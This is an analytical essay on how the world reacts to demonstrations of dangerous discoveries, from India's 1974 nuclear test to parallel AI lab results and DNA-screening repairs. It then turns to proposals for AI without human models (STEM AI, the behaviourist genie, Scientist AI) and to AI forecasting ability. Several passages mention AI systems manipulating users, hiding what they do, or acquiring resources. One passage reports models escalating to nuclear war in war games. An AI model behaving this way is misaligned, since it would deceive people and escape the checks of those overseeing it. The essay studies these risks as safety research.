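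Hafeez, who works at a research institute in Islamabad, thinks Pakistan would have pursued the bomb with less zeal if India had not tested. This is plausible, and Atomic Archive also reports that Pakistan sped up its programme. Hafeez suggests too that India may not have imagined a nuclear rival in the region. But in April 1970, four years before the test, a classified assessment from the Indian prime minister's office warned that Pakistan would see an Indian bomb as "directed solely against them". Yogesh Joshi, who quotes the assessment, writes that Indian officials nonetheless overlooked what Pakistan was doing in response.

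India made the plutonium for its nuclear explosion with Canadian help, so Canada had the most reason to feel deceived. India had promised to use that help only for peaceful purposes, and said the explosion was peaceful and so kept the promise. Canada disagreed and cut off almost all nuclear assistance to India.

Canada then changed its policy towards everyone else. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020) describes how the Canadian government announced much stricter export conditions in December 1974. It later refused nuclear deals with any country that had not ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. It would supply uranium to Italy and reactors to South Korea only if they ratified the treaty.

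Calling its nuclear test "peaceful" may have helped India in Washington. Hafeez writes that the Nixon administration officially accepted that the test broke no agreement with the United States, and imposed no direct sanctions. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger let American fuel deliveries to an Indian power station continue. The Nuclear Museum says the United States did impose sanctions, but the continued deliveries make Hafeez's account more convincing, at least for the first years. India's usefulness against China probably mattered more to Kissinger than the label did.

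American policy towards the treaty changed much more. In 1969 Nixon had ordered "no arm twisting" of countries slow to ratify. On 23 May 1974, five days after the test, Kissinger ordered a review of that policy. According to O'Mahoney, American officials then led Italy and Japan to believe that they might lose access to nuclear fuel and technology if they stayed out. Italy, Japan and South Korea all ratified within about two years. Ratification had not been certain, because the test had given opponents of the treaty in Italy and Japan an argument for keeping the option of a bomb.

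**The Nuclear Suppliers Group.** Kissinger also authorised secret diplomacy to bring together the main exporters of nuclear technology, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*. Seven of them met in London, and what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group held its first meeting in 1975 (Reitmann, 2025, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*). It published its export guidelines in 1978. The group extended the work of a committee on export conditions that some suppliers had formed in 1971, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*.

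According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's own history, the explosion showed that countries could misuse technology they had received for peaceful purposes. India's description of the explosion as peaceful therefore probably made things worse for India, because it drew attention to the loophole that the suppliers then tried to close.

The reaction was counterproductive when judged by India's stated aim. The National Security Archive notes that India lost much of the foreign technical help that had sustained its civilian nuclear programme. Supporters of the treaty saw the reaction as a success. More than thirty years later, the United States helped India obtain an exemption from the suppliers' rules even though India had not joined the treaty. The exemption ended much of the punishment.

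### Demonstrations that are missing from the table

People remember cases like these because something went wrong, so the table cannot show how often demonstrations backfire. If 50 of 1,000 demonstrations backfire, and people remember 40 of those but only 10 of the other 950, then 80 per cent of the remembered cases will have backfired, although the true rate is 5 per cent.

Estimating a rate would require choosing the cases before looking at how they turned out, for example by taking every paper the American biosecurity board has reviewed or every model a company has released. The board's 2005 review of the 1918 flu papers, which ended with support for publication, would then count as much as the 2011 dispute. Looking at all first nuclear tests would also give a less bleak picture than looking at Hiroshima alone. O'Mahoney cites historians who think China's 1964 test pushed the United States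 towards a more active nonproliferation policy, which helped to create the treaty that India's test later strengthened.

Selection also distorts the patterns among the cases. A table like this one would rarely include a competitor that read about a breakthrough and quietly gave up, because that doesn't make news the way a government ban does. Economists' models predict this kind of discouragement when a competitor is far behind.

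The cases also leave out demonstrations that people ignored. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares worried less about overreaction than about people ignoring warning shots, which are alarming events that stop short of catastrophe. In early 2021 he had urged people to treat COVID-19 as practice for AI by persuading governments to ban research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The pandemic had killed millions of people and few economic interests supported the research, yet he thought the effort had achieved "approximately nothing". He expected AI to be harder because companies have an enormous financial incentive to continue developing it.

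Some readers replied that COVID-19 was only one case. They pointed to the Year 2000 computer bug and the tracking of dangerous asteroids as cases where governments had acted in time. A reader in Britain had found it quite easy to influence policy during the pandemic.

Later events have weakened Soares's example. The US government began cutting off money for this research in 2025 and adopted a lasting ban on funding it in 2026. But that was more than five years after the pandemic began, and it took a change of government. The ban falls well short of a worldwide agreement and covers some research that is unlikely to start a pandemic. Soares was too pessimistic about whether the warning would have any effect, but his doubt that the response would be prompt and sensible still looks reasonable.

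Another essay, *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, argues that warning shots mainly influence people who have already worked out what such events would mean. The writer was alarmed by ChatGPT only after years of thinking about what a talking computer would imply. The American dual-use policy of 2012 is some evidence for this view. Officials could act quickly on the flu dispute because they already had a proposal.

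### When two laboratories find the same thing

A rival that announces a result soon after a demonstration may already have done the work. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about a basic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to determine whether some combination of true and false values can satisfy a long list of short logical conditions. The hypothesis was that the time any method needs grows exponentially with the number of values.

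OpenAI announced its result on 26 October, according to Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model had found its core algorithm ten days earlier, on 16 October, with no human input, and describes the two discoveries as independent. But Anthropic's paper came out after OpenAI's announcement, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity, so from the outside it looked as if Anthropic had hurried to answer a rival.

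The short gap between the papers does not prove that Anthropic had its result first. Two computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, posted their own simpler proofs by 28 October, so a fast reaction was possible. The case for independence depends on the date of 16 October, for which Anthropic is the only source. A laboratory can make such a date checkable by publishing a cryptographic hash of its proof on the day it finds the proof, as Anthropic did in April with unpatched software flaws.

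Even if the date is right, OpenAI's announcement may have determined when Anthropic published. Neither company was racing to sell the algorithm. Szeider calculated that, for any input that would fit in a computer's memory, OpenAI's version is no better than trying every combination. Credit was the main thing left to compete for, which gives the second laboratory a strong reason to publish at once.

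Four weeks later, on 23 November, Anthropic was the first to release a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that certain quantities cannot be computed with a reasonably small number of additions and multiplications. OpenAI released its own proof later that day, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). Anthropic proved that the number of steps for a problem of size *n* must grow at least roughly as exp((log *n*)^(4/3)). OpenAI proved a weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. OpenAI probably found its proof independently, because it would have had little reason to settle for a weaker bound if it had reworked Anthropic's proof.

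By OpenAI's own account, the Navier–Stokes proof was partly a reaction. People dispute how much OpenAI took from its rivals. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked on the problem for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this and said that its model had solved a related problem by entirely different means. Buckmaster's account, quoted by Willison, says the two sides eventually agreed that OpenAI had sent its first prompt after news of the pair's work reached the company. The news could have prompted OpenAI to start even if the company didn't use the pair's method.

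Parallel discovery also limits what a demonstrator can gain by keeping quiet. If two laboratories are ten days apart, the first can delay the news by only ten days. The Franck committee had a much better case for waiting in 1945, when no other country was close to a bomb.

### A study that arranged the repairs first

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025) found that AI design software could alter harmful proteins so that this screening no longer recognised them reliably.

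The researchers had thought about how people might react. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* quotes Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, as saying that offering a solution "helps avoid a knee-jerk reaction" against useful tools. The project began in late 2023 with a workshop paper. The Tech (2025) reported that the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council read the paper at the workshop and advised against distributing it.

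The team worked confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity groups and officials for ten months. They developed updates to the screening software and published only after companies had widely adopted them. In a second test, the updated software caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec.

They also restricted access to the riskiest data and code. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, scientists apply to a nonprofit called IBBIS, where a committee checks who they are and what they plan to do. The most hazardous material is in the most restricted tier, and IBBIS can release it more widely if the danger passes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the system running, and *Science* accepted the arrangement. American officials had wanted such a system for the flu papers but began looking for one only after the researchers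 had written the manuscripts.

The study is good evidence that preparation can repair a weakness before the public hears of it, but much weaker evidence that preparation prevents a counterproductive reaction. The researchers worked with computer predictions and did not show that the altered proteins would still do harm, so officials had less to fear than from a virus that spread among live ferrets. Nobody knows how officials would have reacted to the same findings without the repairs. Most of the published detail also comes from Microsoft, and the case attracts attention because it went well, which creates the same selection problem as cases that attract attention because they went badly.

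The repairs have limits too. The updated software still missed 3 per cent of the most dangerous sequences, and it has no effect at DNA companies that do not use it. In June 2026 most screening was still voluntary and varied in quality, according to Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026). Two American senators, one from each party, have introduced a bill to make screening mandatory, and Microsoft supports the bill. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre was glad that researchers had noticed the problem early, but thought it would be much harder to recognise dangerous proteins that nobody has designed yet.

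*Preparing for a warning shot* says that almost nobody in AI safety plans what to do after an alarming event. Anthropic did prepare for Mythos, but its task was harder because the DNA researchers needed only a small group of companies and software developers to make changes, whereas Anthropic depended on the maintainers of many separate open-source projects, who could not keep up with the flaws it found. The export order in June concerned Fable 5's safeguards, so repairing the open-source flaws sooner would not have prevented it.

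## Could an AI that does not model people foresee these reactions?

The researchers who found the gap in DNA screening planned for an overreaction because they had some idea of how officials behave. Several AI safety researchers have proposed building AI systems with as little knowledge of people as possible, in the hope that such systems could make scientific discoveries without being able to deceive their users. Such a system could estimate how hard its discoveries would be to copy, but it usually could not predict how people would react to them.

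### Proposals for AI without human models

A human model is a representation inside an AI system of how people think, choose or behave. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) asked AI safety researchers to put more effort into systems that work without human models. They did not want to abandon other approaches, and they wrote that their arguments were not meant to be decisive.

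Kumar and Garrabrant were mainly concerned with checking an AI system's work. Suppose a system designs the public transport of a new city, and engineers judge the design by reading it. A system that models what people approve of may produce a design that looks good but works badly. If the system models only transport, a design that looks good is more likely to work well. They compare this to an exam, where a student who has studied only past papers can get a high mark without knowing the subject.

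They also thought that mistakes in building a system would be more dangerous if the system knew a lot about people. In 2019 a coding error reversed the reward in one of OpenAI's experiments with a language model. Human raters had given very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The staff were asleep and discovered this only after training finished. Knowledge of psychology would also help a faulty system manipulate its users or hide what it was doing.

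In 2020 Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, described a proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train an AI only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it was not considering anything else. This restriction might make inspection easier, because inspectors may be able to tell thinking about physics from thinking about people. Telling honest help from manipulation may be harder, since both involve thinking about people.

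Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky. A "genie" here is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. A behaviourist genie could model minds only in as much detail as an approved list of models allowed. The limit would apply to its models of its programmers, other AI systems and even distant alien civilisations. The genie could still use simple models of people if they were on the list.

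All these writers conceded that the restriction has drawbacks. Kumar and Garrabrant pointed out that useful tasks are hard to specify without referring to what people want, and that systems with human models might perform better. Hubinger noted that STEM AI could not help researchers make later AI systems safe for people, although its discoveries might make dangerous systems easier to build. Arbital calls the limit on a behaviourist genie very severe. A reader replied there that it would be shocking if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, and that if an AI system became dangerous as soon as it thought about people, something was deeply wrong with it anyway.

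### Work since 2025

Ho (2026) describes specialised models that have learned the properties of cosmic objects or that help chemists find better molecules, but writes that a truly general scientific model has not yet been achieved. The most successful AI systems in mathematics are trained on more than scientific data. Claude, for example, which refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, learned from a vast amount of human writing.

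Developers can remove a single subject from a model's training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter for text related to biological threats. It uses a list of terms to flag suspicious documents, which a small language model then checks. That check took less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the main model. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on filtered data were also hard to teach the subject later, even with 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of text about biological threats.

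Removing text about people from an AI's training data would be much harder than removing text about biological threats, because people appear in nearly everything humans have written and biological threats take up only a tiny part of it.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helps run the nonprofit LawZero, wants to limit an AI's agency, whereas STEM AI limits what the system knows. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would estimate the probability of answers to questions but have no goals of its own. LawZero describes agency as depending on intelligence, goals and the ability to act, and Scientist AI limits the last two.

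Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a disinterested predictor could model human plans and deception, and forecast the effects of its own answers, without favouring any outcome. It would distinguish "someone claimed this" from "this is true" when learning from text, and its training would never reward it for the consequences of its answers. They prove that, under stated assumptions, training would rarely produce a dangerous predictor.

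The proof does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and what the step that separates claims from facts must do has been specified, but the step has not been built. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise describes the argument as resting on assumptions, not as a guarantee. The essay *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons. If the method did work, users could ask a Scientist AI how a government would respond to a discovery, which they could not usefully ask STEM AI.

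### Technical and human forecasts

An AI that does not model people could make many of the technical forecasts needed to predict a reaction to a demonstration, but few of the human ones. The technical forecasts cover how hard the result is to copy, what materials and time a copy needs, and whether anyone could make one in secret. The human forecasts cover who will feel threatened, which agency will act, and how people will interpret a statement of intent.

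| Case | Within reach of a technical forecast | Beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | A copy needs uranium, large plants and several years. A country can hide early laboratory work, but a test in the open air leaves debris that aircraft can collect. | Soviet leaders had doubted good intelligence for years, and Hiroshima convinced them. |
| Bird flu, 2011 | Few genetic changes are enough, and other virologists know the methods. A specialist could reconstruct what a redacted paper left out. | American advisers would see the papers as a danger, and the Dutch government would demand an export licence. |
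| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Weaker models can find the same software flaws, so the reported bypass gives attackers little that is new. | Officials already at odds with Anthropic would bar every foreigner from using the model. |

In the Soviet case, the technical forecast would have been a good start, because it gives the earliest date a rival could have a copy. It could not have predicted how much the Soviet project would grow, because that depended on Stalin.

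People could agree on the technical facts about bird flu and still disagree about what to do. Fouchier's group and the minority on the American advisory board both thought others could copy the work but drew opposite conclusions about whether to publish it.

A purely technical forecast would have been falsely reassuring about Fable 5, because the bypass seems to have added little danger but the government still acted. Technical forecasts are more useful for predicting rival programmes than for predicting bans or secrecy. An engineer can estimate how long a rival would need to build something, but officials can act the same day without building anything.

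### An invented example: a broken cipher

Suppose developers ask a system trained only on mathematics to find a fast way to solve a certain kind of equation, and it finds one. Banks, hospitals and governments use a cipher whose security depends on that kind of equation being hard to solve. With the new method, anyone who rents 1,000 processors can recover a secret key in 48 hours. At $2 an hour per processor, that costs $96,000.

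The system could work out a great deal about this discovery. If the work grows with the cube of the key's length, doubling the length raises the cost only eightfold, to $768,000, so longer keys would not solve the problem. The system could list other ciphers that depend on the same equation and establish that an attack leaves no trace, because the attacker needs only a recorded copy of the messages. It could also show how to prove the discovery without revealing the method. The developers could publish the secret key to a public test message, and anyone could check it in a second.

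Such an AI could even estimate part of the risk that others will find the method. Suppose it estimates, from the length of the proof and how much of it uses known theorems, that a full-time team has a 5 per cent chance of finding the method in any month. If two teams are already working on the problem independently, the chance that at least one succeeds within six months is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. If the news brings in 18 more teams, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95¹²⁰, or 99.8 per cent. The news would also show that the method exists, which would raise each team's chances.

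The forecast therefore depends heavily on how many teams join in. That number cannot be derived mathematically, because it depends on who hears the news and what they fear or hope to gain.

Other reactions would be even harder for such an AI to foresee. An intelligence agency might ask the developers to keep quiet so that it could read foreign messages. Foreign governments might suspect that the developers had been reading their messages for months, and a denial would do little to reassure them. Legislators might ban AI research on ciphers, which would also stop people from designing a replacement. Software companies might supply a new cipher within weeks, but some hospitals might take years to install it.

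These possibilities affect how best to release the result. Publishing the method lets every expert help with repairs but also makes it available to attackers. Publishing only the test key protects the method for a while but may start a race to find it. Telling a few software companies first, as the DNA researchers did, works only if the developers choose companies that can keep a secret.

A system trained only on mathematics might solve the problem without recognising that it had a decision to make. Unless someone had told it that banks use the equation, it would have no reason to treat the result differently from any other theorem.

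### Objections

Even people with a good understanding of others failed to foresee many of these reactions. James Byrnes expected the atomic bomb to make Moscow more cooperative, and OpenAI's staff badly underestimated interest in ChatGPT. A model of people doesn't help if nobody uses it to consider how others will react. But some people predicted reactions correctly, including Franck's committee in 1945 and possibly the forecasters OpenAI hired before GPT-4. The committee succeeded partly because of its technical knowledge, but its warning about lost trust required some understanding of governments.

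The human failures therefore lower the standard an AI system has to meet, but they do not show that models of people are useless, since people who have such a model can at least be asked to use it.

A better objection is that crude rules might predict many of these reactions. The cases suggest a few, such as "an organisation with an existing project will ask for more money" and "officials in a hurry will use powers they already have". Rules this simple could go on a behaviourist genie's approved list, and they would be little help in manipulating anyone. The system would need facts about institutions to apply them, such as which ministries have which powers, but it would not need psychology.

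The rules would still be unreliable. They come from a biased selection of cases, so a system that relied on them would expect trouble too often. It also could not use them to predict which of several offended agencies would act, or when. Someone who had applied them to Fable 5 might have foreseen that the Commerce Department could send a letter, but not that the letter would cover Canadians.

Some useful rules do not mention people. Developers could require a system to stop and alert them whenever someone could reproduce its result for less than $1 million without leaving a trace. The broken cipher would meet both conditions. The system would not know why its developers cared, but they could consider how people might react before anyone outside learned of the result.

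Another objection is that scientific writing contains a lot of information about people. Papers name their authors and funders, epidemiologists study how the public responds to advice, and medical journals include a lot of psychology. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that even abstract puzzles carry some information about the people who designed them. A system trained on science would probably learn an incomplete model of people even if its developers didn't want it to. A capable system with goals might also start studying people on its own, because people control the resources it needs.

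What a STEM AI learns about people from scientific papers weakens the safety argument for it more than it improves its forecasts. Someone who had read every chemistry journal would know which governments fund chemistry, but would still predict poorly how a frightened minister behaves. The system could likewise learn enough about people to become harder to check without learning enough to predict their reactions.

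### How well AI systems predict people

General-purpose AI systems are now good at forecasting events that depend on people. In July 2026 several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A computer program generates some of the test's questions from data series, such as share prices and records of armed conflict. The others come from prediction markets and similar websites and often concern unusual events. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked slightly above the typical superforecaster on the market questions, which are more like predicting a government's reaction.

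The superforecasters in this comparison last made predictions in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate how they would do on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a human record that is no longer updated. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also says that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

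The other weakness is that entrants see the market price, which is already a forecast based largely on human judgement. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the results in August and found that, of the entrants with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price they had received and none reliably did better. An AI system could therefore score well by staying close to that price. It could not do this when forecasting the reaction to a discovery that is still secret, because nobody would be trading on that reaction.

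Live tournaments, in which people and AI systems answer the same new questions, avoid the problem of the old human record. They also keep information about the outcome from leaking in, which *AI forecasting in 2026* explains often happens in tests on past events.

The forecasting website Metaculus has run live contests between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score of the AI team against the professionals, where zero is a draw:

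| Contest | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in the summer of 2026 was far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system, and a team of all 274 systems did much worse than the best ten. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.

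In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked more closely at how AI models reason about governments. They chose 11 moments early in the 2026 Middle East war, which began after the models' training data ended. For each moment, they gave the models only earlier news reports and asked questions that later events could help answer, 42 in all. They mainly read and compared the models' reasoning instead of scoring it, and judged it more reliable on economics and logistics than on political signals and leadership.

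One of the models' weaknesses was judging whose words mattered. Before the first strikes, every model classed the American military build-up as serious, but some gave more weight to reports of progress in the talks. Later, one model rated direct British involvement as fairly likely, partly because opposition politicians were demanding it, even though Britain had chosen to stay out of the first strikes and had withdrawn its ships from the Gulf. Someone forecasting reactions to a demonstration could make the same mistake and prepare for the loudest critic while overlooking the official with the power to act.

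In simulated nuclear crises, AI models predicted their opponents well until conditions changed. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as leaders of rival powers. On every turn, each model predicted the other side's move before choosing its own. Each move had a value on an escalation scale, where the use of tactical nuclear weapons began at 450 and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149.

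Deadlines made some forecasts badly wrong. GPT-5.2 had usually shown restraint, and in two games Gemini predicted that it would stop short of a nuclear strike. In both games, GPT-5.2 escalated sharply on the last turn, and a random accident in the game turned its move into all-out war. Gemini had even raised the possibility that GPT-5.2's empty threats were hiding preparations for a real attack.

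A demonstration can also make past behaviour a poor guide by changing conditions. The opponents in these games were AI models, so the errors do not show how well the models would predict people. Payne also cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, in which older models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

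### Would the restriction remove this skill?

All these AI systems learned from human writing, so a system that does not model people would lose most of what makes them good at forecasting. It could still extend a series of share prices if someone supplied the figures, because that needs statistics more than psychology. It would do badly at predicting one-off political events.

Tournaments also don't test all the skills that demonstrators need. People supply the questions in a tournament, whereas several demonstrators failed because they never thought of the audience that reacted. Anyone asked "Will the Commerce Department restrict Fable 5 by 30 June?" already has the most useful hint. Most tournament questions are also about what will happen, but a demonstrator needs to know how much its own action would change the outcome. An AI system with a good tournament record might therefore still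 give mediocre advice on whether to publish. A system that does not model people would be worse, because it would struggle both to think of these questions and to answer them.

### Who should decide on release?

Developers who still want a science-only system could leave the decision to people. The system would supply the technical forecast, and a panel, which could include both specialists and general forecasters, would judge the likely reactions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term risks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 shorter-term questions that had answers by mid-2025.

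This arrangement keeps the main advantage of the restriction, because the system cannot tailor its results to please the panel. However, a panel that needs a week for each result cannot keep up with a system that produces a hundred a day, and every member is another person who could leak. The panel's advice is also useless if the company ignores it, as OpenAI apparently did with some of its forecasters' advice on GPT-4.

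A separate AI system could make the human forecasts much faster. Bengio and colleagues describe a guardrail that could do this. It would compare the chance of a specified harm if the system released an answer with the chance if it stayed silent. It would withhold the answer if the log-odds of harm rose by more than a set threshold. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.)

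Suppose a hasty ban has a 1 per cent chance if a laboratory withholds a discovery and a 5 per cent chance if it publishes. Publishing raises the odds of a ban from 1/99 to 5/95, a factor of about 5.2, whose natural logarithm is 1.65. A guardrail with a threshold of 1 on this logarithm would block publication, and one with a threshold of 2 would allow it. People would still have to set the threshold and think to include hasty bans among the harms to check for.

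Using a separate predictor also brings back the human model that the developers wanted to avoid, although in a system that does not choose its own goals. The developers would have to keep the predictor's knowledge of people out of the science system. If they trained the science system on the predictor's verdicts, it would gradually learn what people tolerate. Limiting each verdict to yes or no would reduce how much it could learn, because a thousand such verdicts carry at most 1,000 bits, the equivalent of 125 characters of plain text, whereas written explanations could carry far more.

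The simplest remedy is to hold every result back unless someone decides to release it. This doesn't require a forecast, and it gives people time to make one. But if the results are medicines, patients have to wait for them. Secrecy also doesn't protect anyone from a danger that others may discover. In the cipher example, there is a 46 per cent chance that another team finds the method within six months even if the developers say nothing. If the developers haven't told software companies either, nobody will have started on the repairs by then.

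Briefly delaying results that cross a technical threshold, then letting people decide what to do with them, would give up much less than holding back everything. A separate predictor could help those people by suggesting audiences they had overlooked. A long delay could itself provoke the reaction the developers feared. If a leak revealed that a company had been able to break a common cipher for a year, foreign governments would have good reason to suspect it had done so. The company could use a cryptographic hash to prove when it made the discovery, but not to prove that it had never read anyone's messages.
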